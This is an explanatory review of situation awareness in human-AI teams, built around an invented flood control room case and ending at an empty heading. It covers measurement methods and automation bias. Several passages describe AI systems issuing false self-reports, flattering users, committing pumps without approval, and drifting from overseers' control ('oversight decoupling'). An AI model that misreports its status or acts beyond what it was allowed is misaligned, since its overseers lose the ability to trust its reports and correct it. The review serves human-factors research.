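# Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams When an AI System Fails in a Crisis

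## Situation awareness, sensemaking and the ways AI systems fail

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them, and of what is likely to happen next, while they do urgent work. Fighter pilots reportedly used the phrase well before researchers took it up in the late 1980s. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have since applied it to air traffic control, operating theatres, power stations and the emergency services. In many of these settings, people now act partly on the outputs of AI systems. When such a system is wrong, stops working or behaves unexpectedly, the team can misunderstand what is happening and have little time in an emergency to correct the mistake.

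An invented case illustrates the terms. At two in the morning, a river is rising upstream of a small town. A duty manager, a forecaster, an evacuation officer and a radio operator are in the flood control room. A forecasting model uses rain radar and river gauge data to predict that the river will peak at 3.1 metres at the town bridge around five o'clock, half a metre below the top of the flood wall. Its map shows Mill Lane, a mile upstream, staying dry all night. Then a field crew radios from Mill Lane to report that the water is over their boots.

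Fallen trees have jammed against a footbridge just above the nearest gauge, and water is backing up behind them into the lane. The gauge correctly shows a low river, and the model has processed the readings as its builders intended, but its forecast is wrong. This is an AI failure, which means a wrong output, a missing output, or an action the team did not expect, whether or not the software worked as designed. The output is also opaque, meaning that the person receiving it cannot see or interpret its basis in the time available. The screen shows 3.1 metres without showing how heavily that figure depends on one gauge below a footbridge. If the manager keeps the lane open because the map shows it dry, that is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

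### The three levels

Mica Endsley, whose model dominates the field, defined situation awareness in 1988 and set out the full theory in 1995. Her definition has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee's survey of the research, builds on the same three levels.

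In the control room, level 1 is perceiving the gauge reading and the crew's report. Level 2 is realising that something between the lane and the gauge must be holding water back. Level 3 is predicting that if the trees give way, a surge will reach the bridge well before five and may top the wall. A person can reach level 1 without reaching level 2. For example, the manager may hear the radio call clearly, look at the gauge, and conclude that the crew are in the wrong street.

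The higher levels also affect the lower ones. People's expectations guide what they look at, so a forecaster who projects a slow, even rise will watch the bridge gauge and not think about Mill Lane until somebody calls from there.

The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, but this count doesn't show how often studies found no such link. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, think the concept is useful but note that people sometimes perform well with poor awareness, or poorly with good awareness. The manager might, for example, close Mill Lane for an unrelated reason and be right by luck. The findings also depend a good deal on how researchers score awareness, which they often do by questioning people partway through a simulated task.

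### Team, shared and distributed awareness

Team situation awareness is the degree to which every team member has the situation awareness that his or her own job requires. If the radio operator knows about the water on the lane but the evacuation officer does not, the team falls short, however well informed its members are on average, because the evacuation officer is about to send a minibus that way.

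Shared situation awareness is narrower. It is the degree to which team members have the same situation awareness on the matters they all need to know. In a flood, for example, the evacuation officer needs to know which residents cannot walk, and the forecaster needs flow rates. Neither has much use for the other's details, and sending everything to everyone would make the few important items hard to find. Both need to know which streets will flood, by when, and whether the forecast still holds.

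Endsley and Jones listed four things that help a team build shared situation awareness, and the National Academies apply the list to teams that include AI systems. The team has to know what information needs sharing. It needs devices for sharing it, such as a common map or a radio channel. It also needs mechanisms, mainly shared mental models, so that "the wall may go" means the same thing to everyone. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, working on training for the US Navy, centred their account on how shared mental models lead to team awareness. Finally, the team needs processes, such as a habit of questioning assumptions out loud.

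Emergencies tend to remove these. The National Academies' chapter describes the problems of ad hoc military teams, whose members sit in different places, come and go on different shifts, answer to unclear hierarchies and have rarely worked together. A team responding to a flood at night would face most of these problems by the second shift change.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and several colleagues developed a different theory, distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools rather than to any one person. The gauge holds one part of it, the map another, and the field crew a third. Exchanges of information, which they call transactions, keep the system working, and each exchange changes the information. Stanton and colleagues give the example of two pilots in a cockpit who hear the same air traffic instruction. The pilot flying and the pilot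 monitoring take different things from it because they have different jobs. Their awareness is compatible, which is all a team needs according to this theory.

Their brief account of Air France 447, the airliner lost over the Atlantic in 2009, shows what the wider view adds. The aircraft's systems had no valid airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, which flight parameters were behind the disconnection, or what control inputs the situation called for. An analyst who looked only at the pilots would start with their confusion and miss the loss of airspeed data that led to it.

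Endsley's definition of shared awareness requires team members to have the same picture only where their needs overlap. Stanton and colleagues object that shared awareness treats team members as needing identical pictures, so some of the dispute is about a position nobody quite holds. The two camps still disagree about the overlap itself. An evacuation officer takes "Mill Lane is under water" to mean that a road is closed, while a forecaster takes it as evidence of a blockage. Both have the same fact, but it would be a mistake to expect them, or train them, to understand it in the same way.

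Stanton and colleagues themselves conclude that no one theory is best and that the choice depends on the problem. Both theories are useful for understanding AI failures. Endsley's levels help establish what each person knew at 02:10, while the distributed view helps trace how the wrong forecast got from gauge to map to manager. The distributed view also shows that the crew's radio report was not an input to the model, so the forecast would keep showing the lane as dry however often it updated.

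### Sensemaking and mental models

Situation awareness is a state of knowledge. When events do not fit what a team expected, its members repair their awareness through sensemaking, the process of working out what is going on. Endsley counts sensemaking as one of several processes that maintain awareness, and an uncommon one, because people usually recognise a situation at a glance.

Data-frame theory describes how people keep, question or replace a frame, the working explanation they use to decide which data matter and how they fit together. At 02:10 the control room's frame is "slow rise, river inside its banks", so the radio call looks like a mistake about location. Once the forecaster asks how the gauge and the crew could both be right, the frame becomes "the river is blocked", and data that nobody had bothered with, such as the state of the footbridge, become important.

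A mental model, which lasts longer, is a person's set of beliefs about how a system works and what it will do. The forecaster had hers before tonight's rain began. She may believe, for example, that the forecasting model runs slightly high in winter storms. If she also believes, wrongly, that it accounts for blocked channels, she will trust the map over the crew, and her sensemaking will go wrong from the start.

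These three problems need different remedies. A better display may fix a gap in awareness, while sensemaking needs time and someone willing to voice doubts. A faulty mental model usually needs training, well before the crisis.

AI systems blur one of these distinctions. The division of labour used to be stable, so people could hold it in their mental models without having to monitor it. The National Academies point out that when tasks move back and forth between people and software during an operation, everyone also has to keep track of who is doing what.

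### AI failures as the team sees them

Sorting failures by what people in a control room observe is more useful than sorting them by cause, as engineers do, because those people seldom know the cause at the time.

| What the team sees | In the flood control room |
|---|---|
| A plausible wrong output | A forecast peak of 3.1 metres, with Mill Lane dry |
| A flood of outputs | Two hundred street warnings in ten minutes, of which three matter |
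| Silence or a stop | The map no longer updates, or the model shuts down with an error message |
| An unexpected action | Software that controls the mobile pumps sends two of them to another district |
| A false report by the system about itself | The status line reads "all gauges current" when one has been offline for an hour |

Nothing in a plausible but wrong output shows that it is wrong. The team learns of the error from another source, such as a crew at the scene, if at all. The cause may even be hostile. The National Academies' chapter warns of attackers who corrupt the data flowing into a system without shutting anything down, and the resulting output would look just as ordinary.

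A flood of outputs damages perception even if every warning is correct, because nobody reads the few important warnings on the screen.

Silent failures and shutdowns are technically related, but people experience them quite differently. A shutdown with an error message is obvious. It forces a handover, the transfer of a task from the AI system to a person, who may be out of the loop, meaning that they have monitored an automated process for so long that they no longer know enough to step in. When a map stops updating without warning, it looks the same as it would if the river had stopped rising.

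An unexpected action changes both the situation and the team's understanding of it. The manager has to work out why the pumps were moved and what the water will do without them.

A false report by the system about itself may be the worst of the five failures, since people would rely on such reports to detect the other four. The National Academies hope that AI systems will track their own limits well enough to call in a person when needed and attach accurate confidence levels to their outputs. A system that does this badly is arguably more dangerous than one that doesn't attempt it, because a message such as "all gauges current" gives people a reason to stop checking.

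One event can involve several of these forms of failure. The Mill Lane forecast starts as a plausible wrong output. If the manager then asks a chat assistant whether the model has allowed for blockages and gets a confident yes, that answer is a false self-report.

### Why learned models are harder to predict

If the town had kept its old siren, which sounds when the bridge gauge passes three metres, anyone could work out from that rule how the siren would fail. For example, it would stay silent if something held the water back upstream of the gauge. A learned model has no such rule to read. Its builders adjust a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match past records, and each new forecast depends on all the weights together. The forecaster can know the model's average error over ten winters and still have no way to tell whether tonight's error will be unusually large.

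Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, distinguish automation, which carries out its program whatever happens outside it, from autonomy, which adapts through learning and generalisation. This adaptability makes learned systems useful because they can cope with conditions that no rule-writer listed, but it also means there is no list of the conditions they can handle.

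Conventional automation can also confuse its operators. The Air France crew did not know why their autopilot had disconnected. But it followed a fixed rule, disconnecting when it lost airspeed readings, and crews can learn that rule in training.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, place the break later. They count earlier machine learning among the older, bounded systems, because engineers could describe its typical errors and trace them to the training data and the design. On that view, the flood model is one of the older systems. That may be fair from the engineer's perspective, but it doesn't help the manager much, because knowing the kinds of error a model typically makes doesn't explain a particular figure of 3.1 metres.

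Lou and colleagues regard the agent, a system that uses a large language model to plan and act over many steps, as new. They describe three kinds of uncertainty. The first is about the agent's steps. An agent told to protect the town chooses them as it goes, so nobody can inspect them beforehand. The second is about its output, since a fluent situation report reads equally well whether or not there is evidence behind it. The third is about the agent itself. An update, a changed instruction or something in its stored memory can alter how it behaves from one night to the next, sometimes without its users knowing.

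### Whether an AI system is a teammate

Researchers disagree about whether to treat AI systems as members of the team. The debate often confuses the question of whether the software has anything worth calling awareness with whether it can perform a colleague's duties.

Gao and colleagues describe an older view in which only people have situation awareness, and a machine is part of the environment they need to be aware of. In 2022, a National Academies committee instead expected both people and AI systems to need a constantly updated internal picture of the world, themselves and each other, and wanted those pictures aligned. The committee uses AI "self-awareness" to mean only that a system tracks its own performance and capabilities, and says in a footnote that the term does not imply consciousness. Much of the committee's position is also a research programme. For example, it asks whether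 a system's awareness of its own limits can improve coordination.

Gao and colleagues go further towards symmetry. Their Agent Teaming Situation Awareness framework starts from the perceptual cycle, an idea from the psychologist Ulric Neisser: what a person knows directs what they do and look at, and what they find changes what they know. The framework gives the human one such cycle and the AI system another. A third, the teaming cycle, joins them, and it runs like this:

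1. Each agent explores the world and revises its own model of the situation.
2. The agents exchange parts of those models, which together form a "teaming understanding".
3. The team plans from that understanding and divides up the tasks.
4. Each agent carries out its share. The combined action, "teaming control", both samples the world and changes it, and the cycle starts again.

In the flood room, the exchange between people and AI fails because the crew's observation reaches the people but not the model. The framework is useful for exposing this failure, but it is a theoretical proposal assembled from earlier models of awareness. It looks symmetrical partly because it uses the same diagram for people and AI. The paper concedes that it would be unwise simply to copy the methods of human teams, because an AI system is programmed and its social interaction is limited.

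The National Academies' chapter states explicitly that AI systems need awareness of the world, themselves and others. Gao and colleagues cite the publication for this point, yet a few pages later they also claim that its requirements cover only the human side. The requirements and the framework differ less than the 2023 paper suggests. The Academies list what each side must know, and the framework adds an account of how that knowledge moves.

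In distributed situation awareness, a forecasting model can hold part of the system's awareness just as a river gauge can, but this doesn't imply that the model is a colleague. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper by Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), uses "understands" in a modest sense that seems about right. The word refers to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, with no claim about human-like comprehension. A team can check this kind of understanding, for example by seeing whether the forecast changed after the crew's report was entered.

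It is harder for an AI system to take on a team member's duties. In their review *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should be treated as genuine team members, and that people who see them as static tools waste much of what they can do. But they also acknowledge that an AI system cannot be entirely responsible for decisions, and that agents may tell users what they seem to want to hear. Both limits matter greatly in an emergency. A human forecaster who overheard the radio call would be expected to say that her number was wrong, and to answer for it at the inquiry if she had kept quiet.

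Human teammates also check that they have understood each other. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which language models checked less often than people did and wrote as though common ground already existed. Newer models may well do better, but until someone shows that they do so under pressure, calling a system a "teammate" in a control room is risky because it encourages people to assume that the system will alert them when they have misunderstood it.

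### Agents that strain the theory

The theory of team awareness optimistically assumes that team members compare what they expected with what happened, notice the differences and correct them, so that their understanding converges over time. In their 2026 commentary, Lou and colleagues keep Endsley's three levels but argue that when agents have open-ended plans and shifting objectives, this same process can make the team's understanding diverge.

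Such an agent, in charge of the town's pumps, revises its plan every few seconds, so the plan the manager has just understood is already out of date. Its early moves also close off later ones. Once two pumps are on lorries heading across town, the sensible options have changed, whatever anyone has learned since. The agent adjusts to the manager's approvals, but he approved what it suggested, so they can agree more and more while both becoming more wrong. If it shifts its priority from protecting houses to keeping the hospital road open, the corrections he made an hour ago may no longer apply. The status reports can seem sensible throughout. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling", in which the manager shares the agent's account of the situation but has lost control of the policy that drives the agent.

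They therefore suggest that researchers study "projection congruence", the degree to which people and the AI system have similar projections of the future and give similar weight to competing goals. This adds priorities to Endsley's level 3, which is useful because a person and an AI system can have the same forecast for every water level in the valley but different priorities about which street to let flood.

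The argument is plausible, but the commentary reports no new data to support it. Some of the evidence it cites concerns people who let early suggestions from algorithms anchor their thinking, which differs considerably from working with an agent that moves equipment during a storm. The commentary also covers only one person working with one agent and leaves larger groups to later work, whereas a flood control room has four people, a field crew and several pieces of software. Lindley and colleagues do look at groups, and they also describe shared understanding as drifting during work and needing to be rebuilt. But their cases come from scientific and software work over weeks and months, and they describe their framework as untested.

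One proposal in the commentary is concrete enough to try anyway. Lou and colleagues suggest that a person should re-authorise an agent before it extends a plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes subtasks to outside tools. Such a rule would have kept the pump lorries at the depot until the manager agreed to release them.

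## How a team's awareness is measured

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by asking people questions, either during a pause or while they work, or by having them rate themselves. These methods were designed for individuals. With a later method, researchers trace a fault through a whole team. The choice of method matters when an AI system fails because people misled by the system can score well on some methods.

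### Questions and self-ratings

The most widely used measure is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. In the flood control room it would work like this:

1. Researchers interview experienced staff and analyse the goals of each job to establish what each person needs to know. They turn the results into questions at all three levels of awareness.
2. They run a simulated flood, stop it at a moment the participants cannot predict, and blank every screen.
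3. Each person answers from memory, without talking to the others. "What does the bridge gauge read?" tests level 1, "What is happening to the water above the gauge?" level 2, and "Will the river top the wall before five?" level 3.
4. The researchers mark the answers against what was true in the simulation when it stopped, then restart it.

The last step, scoring the answers, needs care when a study is about AI failure. In an ordinary study the displays match the simulated world, so researchers can take the correct answers from either. When the AI fails, the two differ. Suppose the map shows Mill Lane as dry when the simulated river has flooded it. Researchers who score against the map will mark a manager right for saying the lane is dry, while those who score against the simulated river will mark the same answer wrong.

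SAGAT has other limits. It requires freezing the scenario, which is impossible in a real flood and disruptive even in a simulated one. Because people answer from memory, someone who remembers few figures but knows which screen to check will score badly. The score also describes one instant, so it doesn't show how a person found something out or whether they told anyone.

SAGAT is still the best supported of the measures. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, found 38 tools, most with little evidence of validity or reliability, and suggested SAGAT as current best practice. Some of the support for SAGAT is weaker than it appears, because Endsley's high test-retest reliability figures, .92 to .99, come from four fighter pilots.

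Frank Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) for air traffic control in 1998 to measure awareness without freezing the simulation. A telephone rings beside the controller. When she picks it up, a researcher asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher, and she may look at her screen to find out. The time she takes to pick up measures workload, and the time she takes to answer correctly measures awareness.

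SPAM counts knowing where to find information as awareness, but its questions can also draw people's attention to things they had not noticed. If a researcher asks the forecaster how old the gauge reading is, she will check the time stamp and discover that the feed has stopped, which she might not have noticed for another hour. The timing measure also includes only correct answers, so a forecaster who instantly reads a false figure off the map is left out of the result unless the researchers report errors too.

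The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) takes relatively little effort to administer. Participants rate ten items from 1 to 7 after the exercise. Three items concern the situation's demands (D), four concern the attention participants could supply (S), and three concern their understanding of the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S).

Suppose the manager rates the quiet period before the radio call at D = 6, S = 16 and U = 17, which gives 27. He then rates the minutes after he realised that the map might be wrong at D = 16, S = 20 and U = 9, which gives 13. His score has fallen by about half even though his awareness has improved. These ratings are invented, but according to the 2026 review, most studies that compared SART with question-based measures found no significant correlation between them. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than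 awareness.

Confidence is worth measuring separately because overreliance often involves being sure and wrong. QUASA, a method Barry McGuinness developed for military command, pairs true-or-false questions with a rating of how confident the person is in each answer. The ratings help distinguish a manager who is very sure of a wrong answer about Mill Lane from one who gives the same answer but doubts it.

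### Scoring what two people share

To measure shared situation awareness, researchers can ask two people the same questions about things they both need to know and compare their answers. Average scores alone don't measure how many questions both people got right. Suppose the forecaster and the evacuation officer each answer 8 of 10 questions correctly. They are both right on 8 questions if they missed the same two, but on only 6 if they had no mistakes in common.

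| Questions both missed | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

If the pair in the top row also gave the same wrong answers, that Mill Lane was dry and that the forecast still held, they would agree on all 10 questions. The pair in the bottom row agree on only 6, so a score based on agreement would rank them far lower. But at least one of them has the right answer to every question, so a short conversation might correct them both. Talking might not help the first pair, because they share the same errors.

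Agreement on a wrong answer therefore needs to be counted separately, and it can also point to a cause. If all ten questions were equally hard and the two people made their mistakes independently, two people who each missed two questions would miss the same two only about once in 45 times. A misleading map that both trust would easily produce that pattern.

In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) describe Jones and Endsley's list of the possible outcomes when two people answer the same question: both are right, only one is right, both give the same wrong answer, or they give different wrong answers. Jones and Endsley call the same wrong answer inaccurate but shared awareness, while Saner and colleagues prefer to call awareness shared only if it is accurate. Either definition works if researchers count matching right answers and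 matching wrong answers separately.

Their own scoring shows how easily the counts can merge. They studied 17 people training to coordinate military rescues, pausing the exercise 15 times to ask how many incidents were under way and for details of each. For every pair of people they calculated similarity on each question as

1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions each person got right. Two people who are each right about half the incidents get a perfect 1, even if one is right about the first half and the other about the second. The paper acknowledges that the formula cannot separate the pair's agreement with each other from their agreement with the truth.

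Saner and colleagues then lowered the scores of pairs who miscounted the incidents and left the counting question out of the average. This reduced the mean shared score from 0.60 to 0.40. But they squared each person's error, which removes its direction. If three incidents are under way, two people who both report four lose as much as a pair who report four and two, although the researchers say their procedure penalises different wrong answers more heavily than identical ones.

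### Following a fault through the team

Comparing answers in pairs still leaves out the exchanges between team members. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 17 methods for use in command and control and found that all focused on individuals. They wanted a method that could assess people in several places at once, cover both individuals and the team, and work in real time without freezing the task.

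*Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* (Gorman, Cooke and Winner, 2006) treats a team's awareness of a critical change as an activity in which members perceive the change, combine their perceptions and act on them. The paper's measure, Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), starts with a fault that researchers inject. For example, they could cut a communication link while a three-person crew flies a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Observers then record who noticed the problem first-hand, who told whom, and whether the right people acted together in time to overcome it.

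In the flood room, the researchers might stop the gauge feed at 02:00 and leave the last reading on the map. A CAST record could then look like this:

- At 02:07 the forecaster notices that the time stamp has not changed.
- At 02:09 she tells the manager, who tells the evacuation officer at 02:15.
- At 02:18 the radio operator, at the manager's request, asks the field crew to read the river level by eye.
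- At 02:24 the evacuation officer holds back a minibus that was due to leave for Mill Lane at 02:30.

The team has passed, although the radio operator may never have known why he was asking. If the forecaster had noticed but said nothing, or if the manager had dismissed the time stamp as a display glitch, the record would show where the response broke down.

This makes CAST well suited to AI failures. The injected fault can be the AI failure itself, such as a false forecast, a frozen map or a pump that drives off to another district, and researchers don't have to ask a question that would reveal it. CAST also records how one person's suspicion leads to a decision, which SAGAT leaves out.

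CAST also has weaknesses. Each session yields few observations because a fault surprises a team only once. Someone has to decide beforehand who should be involved, and a team may solve the problem in a way the scoring sheet doesn't include. Researchers can't detect what people notice silently unless they add interviews or eye tracking, and even eye tracking doesn't show whether a person took in what they looked at. A sensible approach is to use CAST for the fault, then ask a few SAGAT-style questions to find out what each person believed.

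### Whether the concept is valid

Some critics think these methods measure only a label. John Flach warned in 1995 that explanations based on situation awareness can be circular. Investigators say that an operator made a mistake because he lost awareness, then cite the mistake as evidence that he lost it. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situation awareness a folk concept. They argued that such concepts replace one broad label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into processes, that no observation could prove them false, and that people stretch them to cover almost any event.

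Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept. Researchers can measure awareness against an objective truth, separately from what the operator decides or does. Awareness also differs from workload and trust, and each calls for a different remedy. An overloaded manager needs fewer tasks, for instance, while one who doesn't know that the gauge has failed needs to be told.

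Blaming a team's failure on poor awareness is circular if the failure is also the evidence that awareness was poor. Researchers avoid this when they measure awareness before the outcome or separately from it, as SAGAT does. Accident reports often don't, and CAST only partly avoids the problem because acting in time counts towards the score. Researchers can reduce the circularity by reporting who noticed and who spoke separately from whether the team succeeded.

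The link with performance also counts against the strict version of the charge. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The association would be close to perfect if one were just another name for the other. This finding doesn't show that awareness causes good performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) focused their own meta-analysis on the concern that the concept may miss the psychological processes that produce performance.

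Dekker and Hollnagel still have a case that "low situation awareness" describes a failure without explaining it. A wrong SAGAT answer shows that the manager did not know about the blockage, but not why. He may never have heard the radio call, or he may have heard it and then forgotten or dismissed it. Situation awareness is reasonable to measure, but an inquiry should also establish why it was low.

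### Measuring teams that include robots and AI agents

In 2022, the National Academies committee thought existing measures of shared awareness could be applied to teams of people and AI systems. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) argued that such teams would probably need more complex models than individuals do, and that a standard for individual operators should be set first. In most of the recent experiments, researchers have added questions about the machine to SAGAT.

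In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), participants played a search game with an AI agent and answered questions each minute about where they and the agent were and how much health each had left. Because there were 48 questions in 12 batches, participants may well have learned which facts to memorise. A separate three-question quiz tested whether they could predict what the agent would do in a given scenario. This was useful because a person can know where an agent is without having a good mental model of it.

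*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used one question per level of awareness for each robot vehicle, five times in a trial, and reported improvement as a percentage of the first score. That percentage can mislead because it depends on the starting score. A five-point gain is a 100% improvement for someone who starts at 5 points, but only 25% for someone who starts at 20. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) used both SAGAT and SART with robot swarms to compare what people knew with what they felt they knew.

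*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) compared augmented reality with a mobile interface. Participants answered questions about the robot and their surroundings together at three set points. A researcher drove the robot along a fixed path on a schedule, which can make every trial alike. However, this meant the study did not use the robot's own navigation, which might have produced a real surprise.

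Other researchers want to measure awareness without asking questions, since nobody can pause a working rescue robot to ask them. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested two kinds of brain measurement, one electrical and one using near-infrared light, in small groups of 29 and 24 people. Even if such a signal were reliable, it would probably show how engaged the manager is more readily than which street he thinks is dry.

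Another approach has the machine estimate what the person believes. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024), researchers used SAGAT to test a robot's model of its teammate. They paused a game every 30 seconds, asked the player two multiple-choice questions, and compared the answers with the robot's predictions. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) argues for passive assessment in real settings, but notes that the robot first needs an accurate picture of the world. This requirement is a problem for studying AI failure, because a system that has wrongly recorded Mill Lane as dry will also misjudge the awareness of a manager who has just heard otherwise from the field crew.

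The AI system's own awareness of the situation therefore needs checking too. Lou and colleagues propose looking for evidence at each of Endsley's levels: which inputs the system used, how it represents the task and the person's intentions, and what it expects to happen. To assess its expectations, they suggest recording how far ahead it predicts, how many alternatives it considers and how often it revises them. Measurement does not require the system to have a cognitive architecture that corresponds to human psychological processes, which *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) says AI agents must develop.

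The methods they mention for reading a model's internal state only approximate it, but researchers can already do a simpler check. When they freeze the flood simulation, they can save the model's inputs and forecasts and score them against the simulated river, just as they score the manager's answers. If the manager and the model both indicate that Mill Lane is dry when it is flooded in the simulation, the researchers count that as agreement on a wrong answer.

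Comparing single predictions can miss a disagreement, so Lou and colleagues want to compare the whole range of futures that each side predicts. The forecaster and the model may both give 3.1 metres as the most likely peak. But if she puts the chance of the river topping the wall at one in five and the model puts it at one in a hundred, their forecasts support different decisions about whether to wake the town.

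## Noticing that the AI system is wrong

A forecaster in a flood control room has used the same model for ten winters, and it has nearly always been right. In the first winter she compared every forecast with the gauges and the rain radar, but now she does so only when she has time. If one forecast in 200 is badly wrong and each comparison takes five minutes, she would spend almost 17 hours on comparisons for each error she found. It is hard to call her careless for checking less often, but she will probably be slow to notice that tonight's forecast is wrong.

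### Why people notice late

Researchers call this decline in checking complacency. It tends to set in when a system has worked properly for a long time before its first failure. Employers often make it worse without meaning to because, as the National Academies committee points out, they usually automate a task so that people can do other work, which then takes up their attention. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision, such as a time stamp that stops changing in the corner of a second screen.

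Lack of practice also delays detection. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", one of which is that people lose the skills they will need when the automation can't cope. A forecaster who no longer works out river levels by hand may lose her sense of what four hours of heavy rain does to the valley, and then 3.1 metres won't look suspicious to her.

The job also becomes more passive. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of eye movements during supervisory work, describes operators who used to control a process and now watch systems that very rarely fail. This change makes it harder for them to predict what the system will do and to take in new information. If the forecaster produced a forecast herself, she would have to work out where the water was and where it was going, but she can read one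 off a screen without doing so.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this explanation in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules, and varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delays were associated with low situation awareness. People who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, but the experiment provides more direct evidence for the link between control and awareness than for this cause.

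Automation bias, which is related to complacency, is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, people miss something because the system did not flag it, as when nobody thinks about Mill Lane because the map shows no warning there. In an error of commission, a form of overreliance, they act on the system's wrong advice.

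Experts make these mistakes too. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested that it helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they performed worse with it.

### What more automation costs

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined whether the problem grows as people hand over more of a task. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any stage or took on later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the flood room, software that only collects gauge readings would be at the low end, and software that sends out the pumps by itself at the high end.

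Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and gave tied ranks where a difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
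| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped with routine work but did harm when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, operators who take over after a failure can even be slower or less accurate than if they had worked without automation from the start.

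The second row of the table is mostly about taking over, however. In those experiments the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, so they could easily tell that something had happened. A plausible wrong forecast may be harder to notice. The evidence on noticing is in the awareness row, because Onnasch and colleagues treated errors of omission and commission as signs of poor awareness, alongside scores from methods such as SAGAT. The results in that row are less consistent. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

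Onnasch and colleagues also reported that the loss in performance after a breakdown was much steeper, with a tau of −0.90, when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Their main design advice rests on this boundary: people should stay involved in decisions if they may have to take over. Six experiments covered both sides of the boundary, but the individual results suggest that only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and both were run by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The figure is therefore much less secure than it looks, though the advice may still be right.

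Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such findings to predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection doesn't seem to justify ignoring the pattern, but it is a good reason not to expect a particular control room to follow the averages.

### When alerts multiply

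A system that raises alarms at least gives people something to react to. How much an alarm tells them depends on how common the event is as well as on how good the system is. Let p be the proportion of patients who have the condition, s the proportion of those patients for whom the system raises an alert, and f the proportion of the other patients for whom it raises one by mistake. The share of alerts that are true is then

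sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The share of alerts that are true is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients have a condition, and an AI system detects 80% of those cases. If a crisis raises the system's false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% of the patients without the condition, the share of alerts that are true falls from about 25% to about 10%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ordinary week (f = 5%) | Crisis (f = 15%) |
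|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 16 |
| False alerts | 49 | 147 |
| All alerts | 65 | 163 |
| Share that are true | about 25% | about 10% |

False alerts outnumber true ones even in the ordinary week, because the 980 patients without the condition create many more chances for a mistake. The formula closely matches data from a real hospital system. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 3.3% of nearly 32,000 hospital stays involved sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model detected 62% of these cases and had a false-alarm rate of 12.4%. With these rates, the formula predicts that just under 15% of alerts would be true. The researchers found 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

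A nurse can't see f, and she can learn little about it from her own alerts. If alerts are independent, ten in a row would all be false about 6% of the time in the ordinary week and about 36% in the crisis. Ten false alarms in a row should make her a little suspicious, but they could easily be bad luck. The increase in alerts is much easier to notice, because the ward now gets two and a half times as many.

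The number of alerts is also ambiguous. If the condition had become twice as common, at 4%, the crisis would produce 32 true alerts and 144 false ones, so 18% would be true. The ward would be slightly busier than in the table's crisis column, but its alerts would be much more useful. Staff who feel overwhelmed can tell that something has changed, but not from the count alone whether the model has become worse or the patients sicker.

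### The Epic sepsis model in spring 2020

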